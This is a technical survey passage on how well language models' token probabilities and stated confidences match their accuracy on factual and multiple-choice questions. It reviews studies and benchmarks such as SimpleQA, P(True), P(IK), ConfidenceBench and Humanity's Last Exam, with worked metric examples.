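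For stronger models, the best candidates are SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. Scores on SimpleQA Verified ranged from 11% to 56% in September 2025, and the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience at its launch that November was 39%. Newer models probably score closer to 100%. Neither set serves its purpose if the model can search. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified with tools.

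Models' scores also vary widely on Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5 at 25% in the published results, but the exam measures confidence in expert problem-solving more than in recalled facts. Some of its answers are disputed, so once models approach 85%, it can no longer distinguish a confident mistake from a correct answer that disagrees with the key. The organisers plan a regularly updated version for that stage.

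## Measurements of the probabilities models assign to their answers

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so we can get an answer probability without asking another question or running the model again. It is harder to combine the token probabilities into one number that estimates the chance that the answer is correct. The simplest method tends to give a number that is too low, and the most common correction can make it far too high.

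### Strings and candidates

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of one exact string. Suppose a model, asked which river runs through Baghdad, gives probability 0.30 to "Tigris", 0.25 to "the Tigris", 0.15 to "Tigris River", 0.10 to "Euphrates" and the remaining 0.20 to other strings. It gives the right river a probability of at least 0.70, but the product for "Tigris" is only 0.30. A researcher who uses that product as the confidence will find the model underconfident, even if its probabilities for rivers are perfectly calibrated.

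Jiang and colleagues instead divide the probability of the chosen answer by the total for a set of candidates $\mathcal{I}(x)$:

$$p_N(\hat{y} \mid x) = \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{I}(x)} p(y' \mid x)}$$

The normalised probability depends on which candidates are in the set. With "Tigris" and "Euphrates" as the only two, "Tigris" gets 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Adding "the Tigris" as a third candidate lowers it to 0.46, because normalisation counts the two wordings as separate answers. If the set leaves out the Tigris and contains only "Euphrates" at 0.10 and "Jordan" at 0.01, "Euphrates" gets 0.91, although the model gave it only 0.10 before normalisation.

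Wording can greatly change the probability a model assigns to an answer. One question asks for a description of Addison, who has practised for months for a driving test. The paraphrases "dedicated", "dedication", "commitment" and "devoted" had probabilities of 0.94, 0.39, 0.11 and 0.04. These add up to more than 1, so they can't belong to a single distribution, and each is presumably a share of its own list of candidates. In another example, where the model picks a span from a passage, the candidates "public official" and "public officials" had probabilities of 0.91 and 0.01.

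### Early text generators

Jiang and colleagues tested three families of text generators that were prominent around 2020: Google's T5, Facebook's BART and OpenAI's GPT-2. They also tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on many question sets, and gave BART and GPT-2 the same kind of training. The first group of test questions was multiple choice, mostly on science and common sense. The second was a much harder multiple-choice test, and the third required the model to pick a span from a passage. These are the results before any correction, as accuracy and ECE:

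| Model | Multiple choice | Harder multiple choice | Span from a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 31.3%, 0.231 | 26.8%, 0.248 | 19.1%, 0.166 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | 76.9%, 0.095 | 43.7%, 0.222 | 40.1%, 0.114 |
| BART with UnifiedQA training, 0.4 billion | 66.2%, 0.166 | – | – |
| GPT-2 with UnifiedQA training, 0.7 billion | 41.4%, 0.243 | – | – |

Most confidences were close to 0 or 1. On a question about the process that produces oxygen and sugar, UnifiedQA gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00, after rounding. An 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA had lower errors, and several corrections reduced the errors of both sizes.

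Every question in this study came with answer options or a passage, so none was open-domain in the sense used here. Jiang and colleagues considered datasets with free-form answers but excluded them because they had no good way to grade correct paraphrases. Later papers nevertheless often cite the study as evidence that language models are poorly calibrated at question answering.

The ECE figures also cover all the candidates for each question, including those the model didn't choose. This can make the error look much smaller. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, always giving 0.97 to its choice and 0.01 to each of the others, and gets 77 right. Its chosen answers are overconfident by 0.20. Among the 300 rejected options, 23 are correct, or 7.7%, so that group is underconfident by about 0.067. Over all 400 candidates, ECE is

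$$\frac{100 \times 0.20 + 300 \times 0.067}{400} \approx 0.10$$

The shares for each question add up to 1 and one option is correct, so the excess confidence in the chosen options equals the missing confidence in the others. With four options and this pattern of errors, ECE over all candidates is half the ECE over the chosen answers alone. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, count only the top option in their ECE and note that this gives a larger error than counting all of them. UnifiedQA's 0.095 on the first group could therefore correspond to a gap of nearly 0.2 between confidence and accuracy on the answers it would give.

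### Span scores in a search system

Si and colleagues tested a true open-domain system. Its retriever represents the question and each Wikipedia passage as vectors and returns the passages that best match the question. Its reader, built on Google's BERT model, then gives each passage a score $z^{\text{psg}}$ and gives each position in the passage two scores, one as the start of a possible answer and one as the end. These scores are not probabilities, so Si and colleagues convert them to confidences with the softmax function, which is the temperature scaling formula with the temperature set to 1.

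Their "joint" method takes the ten best spans from each of the ten best passages, 100 candidates in all. The confidence in the span from position $s$ to position $e$ in passage $i$ is

$$c_{i,s,e} = \frac{\exp\left(z^{\text{psg}}_i + z^{\text{start}}_{i,s} + z^{\text{end}}_{i,e}\right)}{\sum_{(i',s',e') \in C} \exp\left(z^{\text{psg}}_{i'} + z^{\text{start}}_{i',s'} + z^{\text{end}}_{i',e'}\right)}$$

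where $C$ is the set of candidates. The "pipeline" method first picks the passage with the highest score, then applies the softmax only to the start and end scores of the ten best spans in it.

The pipeline method ignores uncertainty about the choice of passage. Suppose one passage has a score of 2 and contains "Tigris" with a combined start and end score of 4 and "Iraq" with 1. A second passage has a score of 1 and contains "Euphrates" with 4 and "Iraq" with 1. The pipeline method uses only the first passage and gives "Tigris" a confidence of 0.95. The joint method gives it 0.70 because it also counts the spans in the second passage, where "Euphrates" scores nearly as high. However, the joint method counts the same answer in two passages as separate candidates, so if the second passage's best span were also "Tigris", the confidence would still be 0.70.

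Si and colleagues trained the system on Natural Questions and tested it there and on three other sets. They report accuracy by exact match, ECE, the instance-level calibration error and MacroCE. The last two are enough to recover the average confidence on correct and wrong answers, $\bar{c}^{+}$ and $\bar{c}^{-}$, because for accuracy $a$

$$\text{instance-level error} = a\,(1-\bar{c}^{+}) + (1-a)\,\bar{c}^{-}$$

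and MacroCE gives the same two quantities with equal weights. The last two columns of the table come from solving these equations.

| Question set | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when correct | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Joint | 32.9% | 0.271 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Natural Questions | Pipeline | 34.1% | 0.482 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | Joint | 33.6% | 0.254 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
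| TriviaQA | Pipeline | 34.2% | 0.482 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA | Joint | 24.9% | 0.410 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| HotpotQA | Pipeline | 22.6% | 0.596 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | Joint | 12.4% | 0.417 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| SQuAD | Pipeline | 12.2% | 0.627 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

On Natural Questions, about two-thirds of the system's answers with the pipeline method were wrong, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 0.78. In every row of the table, average confidence exceeds accuracy by almost exactly the expected calibration error (ECE), so essentially all of the calibration error is overconfidence.

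Confidence changed little between question sets. With joint scoring, average confidence was 0.60 on Natural Questions, 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.54 on SQuAD, while accuracy ranged from 12% to 34%. On TriviaQA, neither accuracy nor calibration dropped much. The system was more confident on HotpotQA than on its own training set, although it was right less often.

Exact match accounts for part of the gap, but not most of it. It rejected 14% of the correct answers from the text generator described in the previous section. If it rejected the same share of this system's correct answers, true accuracy on Natural Questions with joint scoring would be about 38%, and the system would still be overconfident by about 0.22.

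A more basic cause is that the softmax makes the candidates' probabilities sum to 1 even when none of them is correct. Si and colleagues note that their candidate set may not contain a correct answer. The system has no "none of these" option, so when retrieval fails, a wrong span still gets the highest probability. This will happen more often on harder questions, which would explain why confidence stayed high on SQuAD.

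### P(True): the probability that an answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic measured a model's confidence in an answer without splitting the probability among different wordings of it. They sample an answer from the model, then show it the original question with that answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token for (A). "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" can both have a P(True) near 1, whereas the probabilities of the model writing each one cannot add up to more than 1.

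The idea of having a model choose between True and False came from their results on multiple-choice questions, which have the same form. Their largest base models had well-calibrated probabilities when the prompt listed the options with letters, so that the model only had to write a letter.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports tests of base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on TriviaQA and five other tasks, including arithmetic and programming. The tests measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true when asked to judge it. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 0.5, though the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher values to correct answers than to wrong ones. Adding 20 worked examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how P(True)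 ranked the answers.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on TriviaQA and the other short-answer tasks. For a question about the third US president, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, then ask whether James Monroe is correct. Combining the sampled answers with twenty worked examples gave the best Brier score on every task. Across the tasks, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than answers in general.

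Models of every size classified answers as correct or incorrect more accurately when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones. This is probably because a model's wrong answers are ones it already assigned a high probability, so it also tends to rate them as plausible when it evaluates them.

Kadavath and colleagues drew the worked examples at random from the test set. Twenty examples marked true or false show roughly how often the model is right on that task, and a model could use this to shift all its P(True) values up or down. The calibration result with 20 examples may therefore partly reflect a slight correction of this kind, and it is weaker evidence of calibration on a single question that a user asks without such examples.

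A small recent test suggests that the calibration of P(True) still varies from model to model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model on 99 TriviaQA questions each. The DeepSeek model was underconfident, with an average P(True) of 0.776, an accuracy of 0.909 and an ECE of 0.133. Sonnet's ECE was 0.075. Both models generally gave correct answers higher scores than wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet, but the DeepSeek figure rests on only nine wrong answers. These results measure answer probabilities only if the scores are the probability of the token "True", rather than numbers the models wrote out, which would be stated confidence.

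### P(IK): the probability of knowing the answer

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The researchers call this probability P(IK), for "I know".

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trains a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The model generates 30 answers to each TriviaQA training question, and each answer is graded. If 20 are correct, the training data includes 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The paper adds a small output layer to the model and trains the whole model to predict these labels at the last token of the question. A perfect P(IK) for the example question would be 20/30, or 0.67, the share of sampled answers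 that are correct.

On held-out TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. Kadavath and colleagues describe it as very well calibrated. For both scores, they counted a question as known if more than half the sampled answers were correct. They graded answers by comparing strings, so the model was trained to predict whether its answers would pass that comparison, even where the comparison graded them wrongly.

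They then applied the model to other tasks and compared it with a second version trained on the first four tasks in this table. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Task | Trained on TriviaQA only (AUROC, Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC, Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864, 0.151 | 0.873, 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928, 0.194 | 0.987, 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (filling in a missing word) | 0.606, 0.431 | 0.853, 0.108 |
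| Python functions | 0.687, 0.164 | 0.881, 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624, 0.200 | 0.752, 0.121 |

The model's ability to rank questions by whether it knew the answer transferred to new tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, it separated known from unknown arithmetic questions even better than it did trivia questions, but its Brier score was worse. On LAMBADA it assigned a low P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, to nearly every question. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would have scored. The models were mostly underconfident on tasks outside their training. The Brier scores on GSM8K make the model look better than it is at judging what it knows, because it gets most of the problems wrong and a low P(IK) is usually right.

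P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it answered correctly, but by just five to seven percentage points, so P(IK) appears to measure mostly general difficulty.

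P(IK) predicts the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct, which is also easy to measure directly by drawing many samples. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) drew 100 samples per question from three open-weight models. On TriviaQA, the average share of correct samples was 49% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 60% for Qwen3-8B and 65% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On SimpleQA, the shares were 1.9%, 3.1% and 3.9%. A calibrated P(IK) for Qwen3-8B would therefore average 0.60 on TriviaQA and 0.03 on SimpleQA, a far larger shift than the search system of Si and colleagues made between its sets.

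### Recent open-weight models

Most recent measurements of answer probabilities concern how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones. In *TRACE*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared a new method with 19 existing ways of scoring an answer, most of them based on token probabilities. Their main test used Alibaba's assistant model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On TriviaQA, the product of all the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.811. The probability of the first token alone did almost as well, at 0.806, so for short factual answers most of the useful information seems to be present as soon as the model starts to write. The probability of the least probable token had an AUROC of 0.795.

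Correcting for length lowered the score to 0.783. On MLQA, a multilingual question set, the same correction lowered the score from 0.812 to 0.694. If a model tends to write more when it doesn't know the answer, length may help predict errors, and the correction removes that information. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had averaged over tokens to keep length from influencing the comparison. Neither correcting for length nor leaving it in is right in general, and the choice can change a study's result.

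Xu and colleagues' new method, TRACE, which gives extra weight to places in the answer where the model's uncertainty jumps, scored 0.835. These figures don't show whether any of the raw probabilities were calibrated. Xu and colleagues report Brier scores only after fitting each method to a separate set of graded answers.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, did measure calibration before correction. They criticise earlier work on uncertainty over meanings for concentrating on discrimination. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by sampling ten answers per question and using another language model to group those with the same meaning. One of their measures adds up the length-corrected probabilities in each group $C_i$,

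$$s(C_i \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C_i} p(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

and divides the result by the total over all groups. Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If the samples were "Tigris" at 0.8, "the Tigris River" at 0.7 and "Euphrates" at 0.5, the confidence in the Tigris would be 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75.

The models were poorly calibrated on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where they had to answer from memory, but already well calibrated on SQuAD, where they could read the passage. This held across a range of measures, including the sum above. The grading was fairly generous, since Lamb and colleagues checked up to four answers from the most confident group and counted the response as correct if any of them was.

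They also tested how well the spread of probability over the groups separated correct from wrong responses. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.761 on TriviaQA, 0.691 on Natural Questions and 0.605 on SQuAD. It was lowest on SQuAD even though calibration was best there. Counting the answers in each group, without using their probabilities, gave 0.766 on TriviaQA and 0.693 on Natural Questions, so the token probabilities did not improve the separation on those two sets.

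A model's scores also depend on the sampling temperature, so even an "uncorrected" result for such a measure reflects a choice of temperature. The figures above are for a temperature of 1. At 0.5, a common choice in earlier studies, the AUROC of the summed probabilities rose to 0.833 on TriviaQA and 0.752 on Natural Questions, with no fitting to the data.

If a model reasons before it answers, researchers must also choose which tokens to include. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) studied this choice on mathematical questions rather than trivia. For every model and dataset tested, probabilities from the whole solution gave a lower ECE than those from the final answer alone, though the confidence intervals overlapped in some cases. The differences at each token were small and became visible only when added up over the whole solution. The reasoning often determines the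 final answer before the model writes it, so a high probability on the answer may show only that it follows from the reasoning.

### Unseen wordings and closed models

Decision theory supports grouping answers by meaning. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) show in *ECUASn* that if all wrong answers harm the user equally and right answers do no harm, the best measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the chosen class. "The Tigris" and "Tigris" are equally useful to a user who wants the name of a river, so each class should contain all answers with the same meaning. The researchers suggest this explains why earlier studies found that probabilities over meanings give better uncertainty scores than probabilities over individual answers.

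No one can compute the probability of a meaning exactly, because it is a sum over every string that expresses that meaning. Sampling finds the common strings, but Lamb and colleagues' measure is still a share among the sampled answers. If all ten samples name the Euphrates, the confidence is 1, whatever probability the model assigns to each string. A list of candidates that omits the right answer has the same weakness. P(True) does not require adding up the probabilities of different wordings, but its value depends on the prompt and the worked examples.

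Most of these methods also require token probabilities, which companies rarely provide in full for closed models. With the possible exception of the Sonnet result, every answer probability in this section comes from a model with public weights or from Anthropic's 2022 work on its own models. The recent open-weight results on raw probabilities are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026. For most closed models, outside researchers have to use the confidence a model writes down or the variation in its answers when they repeat a question.

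## Measurements of the confidence models state in words or percentages

A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" the same way it generates an answer, by choosing likely tokens, so the number is not guaranteed to reflect the probabilities that produced the answer. Researchers can check stated confidence only by grading the answers and comparing it with how often they are correct, and the result depends partly on how they ask the model for its confidence.

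### How researchers ask

The simplest method is to ask the model for its answer and its confidence in one reply. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues asked for "your best guess and a confidence score between 0% to 100%" in a fixed format that a program can read. Humanity's Last Exam later adopted their set-up.

Researchers can also ask the model for several ranked guesses, each with a probability. For the Baghdad question, a model might write "Tigris 80%, Euphrates 15%, Jordan 5%", and the researchers score only the top guess. Listing alternatives may keep the model from assigning nearly all the probability to its top guess. Another option is to ask for the model's confidence in a second turn, after it has answered. Some researchers ask for a phrase such as "fairly sure" instead of a probability, and then have to convert the phrase to a number.

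Asking for a best guess gets models to answer questions they would otherwise decline. With SimpleQA's ordinary prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of the questions unanswered and o1-mini 28.5%. Studies also treat refusals differently. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) excluded hedged replies and replies that its program could not read. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted a refusal on a four-option question as a random guess at 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would favor models that refuse most often on hard questions. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models that answer that they don't know almost always give a confidence near zero, so the number adds little information.

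Models, like people, tend to state probabilities as round numbers. On one of Michael and colleagues' question sets, 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those stated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. Rounding can lower AUROC because it creates ties.

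### Early studies

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic questions. The stated confidence was well calibrated, and it remained moderately calibrated on types of arithmetic not covered in training.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted assistants such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence, without training them to do so. On TriviaQA and two other question sets, the stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

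In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared prompts, sampling methods and ways of combining several replies. They found that stated confidence was usually too high, though less so in more capable models. This is consistent with the results of Tian and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with the answer probability. Stated confidence can be closer to accuracy than the answer probability is and still be well above accuracy.

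### SimpleQA and TriviaQA

In 2024, Wei and colleagues collected stated confidences on SimpleQA from OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and sorted them into 15 equal-width bins. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, which they took as a sign that the models have some information about how reliable their answers are. But all the models overstated their confidence by a wide margin. Because of how the trainers selected the questions, the size of this gap is a less reliable guide to GPT-4o's calibration on ordinary questions than the upward trend is.

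*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* used an adapted version of the same prompt in 2026 on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and found that models from several families consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. Establishing miscalibration would also require knowing what share of the high-confidence answers were wrong, since even a calibrated model gets some of them wrong.

On TriviaQA, stated confidence can rank correct answers above wrong ones very well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for its two models on 100 questions, after corrections for errors in the benchmark. These figures are imprecise because each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers. In an exploratory check of 100 claims from generated biographies, the models were only modestly more confident in supported claims than in contradicted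 ones.

Smaller models do worse. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* compares several sources of confidence on TriviaQA for three open-weight models. The Brier scores here compare confidence with the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are correct, so they are lower than ordinary Brier scores and not comparable with them. The probe in the last row is a small predictor trained on the model's internal activations.

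| Source of the confidence | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number between 0 and 1 | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, three examples in the prompt | 0.280 | 0.272 | 0.122 |
| P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Olmo's stated confidence was hardly better than a random number, which is an easy baseline to beat. If the share of correct answers to a question is $s$, a uniformly random confidence has an expected squared error of $\tfrac{1}{3} - s + s^2$. Combined with the models' average accuracies of 49%, 60% and 65%, this implies that always stating the average accuracy would give squared errors of roughly 0.19, 0.19 and 0.16. Only gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence has a lower error than this constant baseline.

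### The preregistered study and the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan before running the study, which made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six question sets. None of the sets requires a free-form factual answer. The closest to open-domain questions are BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) and SciQ (four-option science questions). On most sets, the models reasoned briefly before responding. On multiple-choice questions, they gave a probability for every option.

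The paper reports average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. Weighting each set's results by its number of questions gives 81% and 72%, so the nine-point gap is more reliable than either average. The averages for each set, across all 11 models, are as follows.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap in points | Gaps of individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles, five options) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 | −15 to +55 |
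| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 | +2 to +44 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 | −3 to +17 |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 | −4 to +27 |
| SciQ (science, four options) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 | −15 to +3 |
| SAT-EN (reading, four options) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 | −22 to +2 |

People show the same pattern, which psychologists have known since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. They are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Among the models, the pattern was clearest on the logic puzzles. Four models solved 95–97% of them, while the other seven solved 29–45% with an average confidence of 78%.

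Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most three percentage points but underconfident by up to 97. Michael and colleagues also argue that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If confidence only partly adjusts as questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence and a gap opens. This explanation doesn't require a motive such as vanity, in people or in models.

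Comparisons between question sets are weak because the sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. LifeEval was designed to avoid this. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts the age at death, and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. On average, models were overconfident at the one-year margin, where they stated 34.2% confidence and the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident at the 20-year margin, where the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Some models had evidently memorised the life tables, but the same pattern appeared in replies that showed no evidence of this.

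A statement such as "this model is overconfident by nine points" means little without the question set. The same model could well be underconfident on a set where it answers most questions correctly and badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 recent closed models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, in four groups of 50: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that a model could not know. One question of the last kind asks for the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. The word-recall questions, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, are the nearest to open-domain questions, though the options are given.

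Each model answered every question three times. The table shows seven of the models and a human volunteer. The last column gives the Brier score, $a(1-a)$, that each would have got by always stating its own average accuracy $a$.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
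| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score. Gemini's score owes more to its accuracy. Opus improves almost twice as much over the score it would get by giving every answer the same confidence, so its stated confidences are more informative about which answers are right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored as well with a single constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better. Flash-Lite placed nearly all its confidences either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its answers in the upper group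 were often wrong.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options with a confidence of 25%. This sounds more damning than it is. A perfectly calibrated model with a constant confidence and an accuracy anywhere between 25% and 75% also scores worse than 0.1875, because the Brier score is lenient towards a guesser who is usually wrong and expects to be. The constant-confidence column is a fairer comparison.

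On the unknowable questions, the models tended to state 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that, perhaps because the options contained clues to the answers. This is a fairly harmless kind of underconfidence.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports RMS calibration errors above 70% for most models. Newer entries on the public leaderboard have lower errors. In August 2025, 26 of the 33 entries on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had errors above 70%. By late 2026, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page had 55 entries. Among those with a published calibration error, the 12 most accurate had errors between 20% and 57%. The entry with the highest accuracy, 54.8%, had an error of 39%.

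Much of this improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that claims 100% for every answer has an RMS error equal to its share of wrong answers, so its error falls whenever it gets more questions right. The last column below gives this share for each model. The results for the first three models are from the published paper, and the rest are leaderboard values that the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* matched to model names in May 2026.

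| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a much lower calibration error than GPT-4o, but it is barely better calibrated than a model that is certain of every answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro are much better calibrated than either. One leaderboard entry with an accuracy of 46.5% has a calibration error of 20%, the lowest listed, so high errors are not inevitable on these questions. The exam uses questions that earlier models failed, but this can't explain the differences between these newer models.

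Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is another example of how poorly calibration on one benchmark predicts calibration on another. It ties for first on ConfidenceBench, with an ECE of 0.086. The two tests differ in subject, prompt and measure, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large is consistent with the hard-easy effect.

### Human trivia players

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig et al., 2025) compares models with people who are used to judging their own certainty. Each of its 243 questions has at least five sentences of clues, ordered from hard to easy, that all point to the same answer. As in quiz bowl, a team may interrupt at any point by buzzing. A correct answer earns ten points and a premature wrong one loses five, so a good player buzzes only when confident enough. On a question about Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed early and answered "Rodin statues", while a human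 team waited and answered correctly.

Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct) played 93 matches. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers far more often than the human teams, especially early in a question. The best quarter of the human teams buzzed correctly at more than twice the rate of the best model. Sung and colleagues conclude that people were less accurate than the models overall but generally better calibrated, since the models were more confident than people when wrong and less confident when right.

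The matches are weaker evidence about stated confidence than they may appear. Sung and colleagues collected stated confidence, but the models buzzed when a score based on token probabilities passed a threshold chosen on older, easier questions. The writers had revised the new questions until GPT-3.5 failed most of the clues, so the same score would probably go with lower accuracy, and the model would buzz too soon. A threshold fitted to the new questions might have removed some of the early mistakes.

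Their measure, CalScore, has a separate problem. For a question $q$ with clues $t$, it is

$$\text{CalScore}_q = 1 - r\big(\mathbb{E}_t[(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\big)$$

where $c_t$ is the model's confidence, $g_t$ is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, $h_t$ is the share of human buzzes so far that were correct, and $r$ rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Lower is better. The factor $1-h_t$ gives more weight to errors made while people are still unsure, when they are least able to spot them. But the score is a straight line in $c_t$. If a guess has a 60% chance of being right, the expected value of $g_t c_t$ is $0.2\,c_t$, and the model does best by claiming 100%. CalScore thus rewards exaggeration, as MacroCE does, and it can reach zero only if the model is always right, fully confident and ahead of every human team.

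The human volunteer in the ConfidenceBench study had a lower ECE (0.053) than any model tested, but two models had slightly better Brier scores. Only one person was tested, with internet access and a minute for each question, so the result doesn't support general claims about how people compare with models.

### How far the prompt changes the number

Small changes in a prompt's wording have a modest effect on stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again with equivalent prompts. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If only answers with a confidence of 0.8 or above were accepted, 4% to 9% of the decisions changed. Such shifts could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but they are too small to explain a 25-point gap on hard questions. Adding examples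 to the prompt doesn't reliably help either, since three examples slightly worsened all three models' scores on TriviaQA in the table above.

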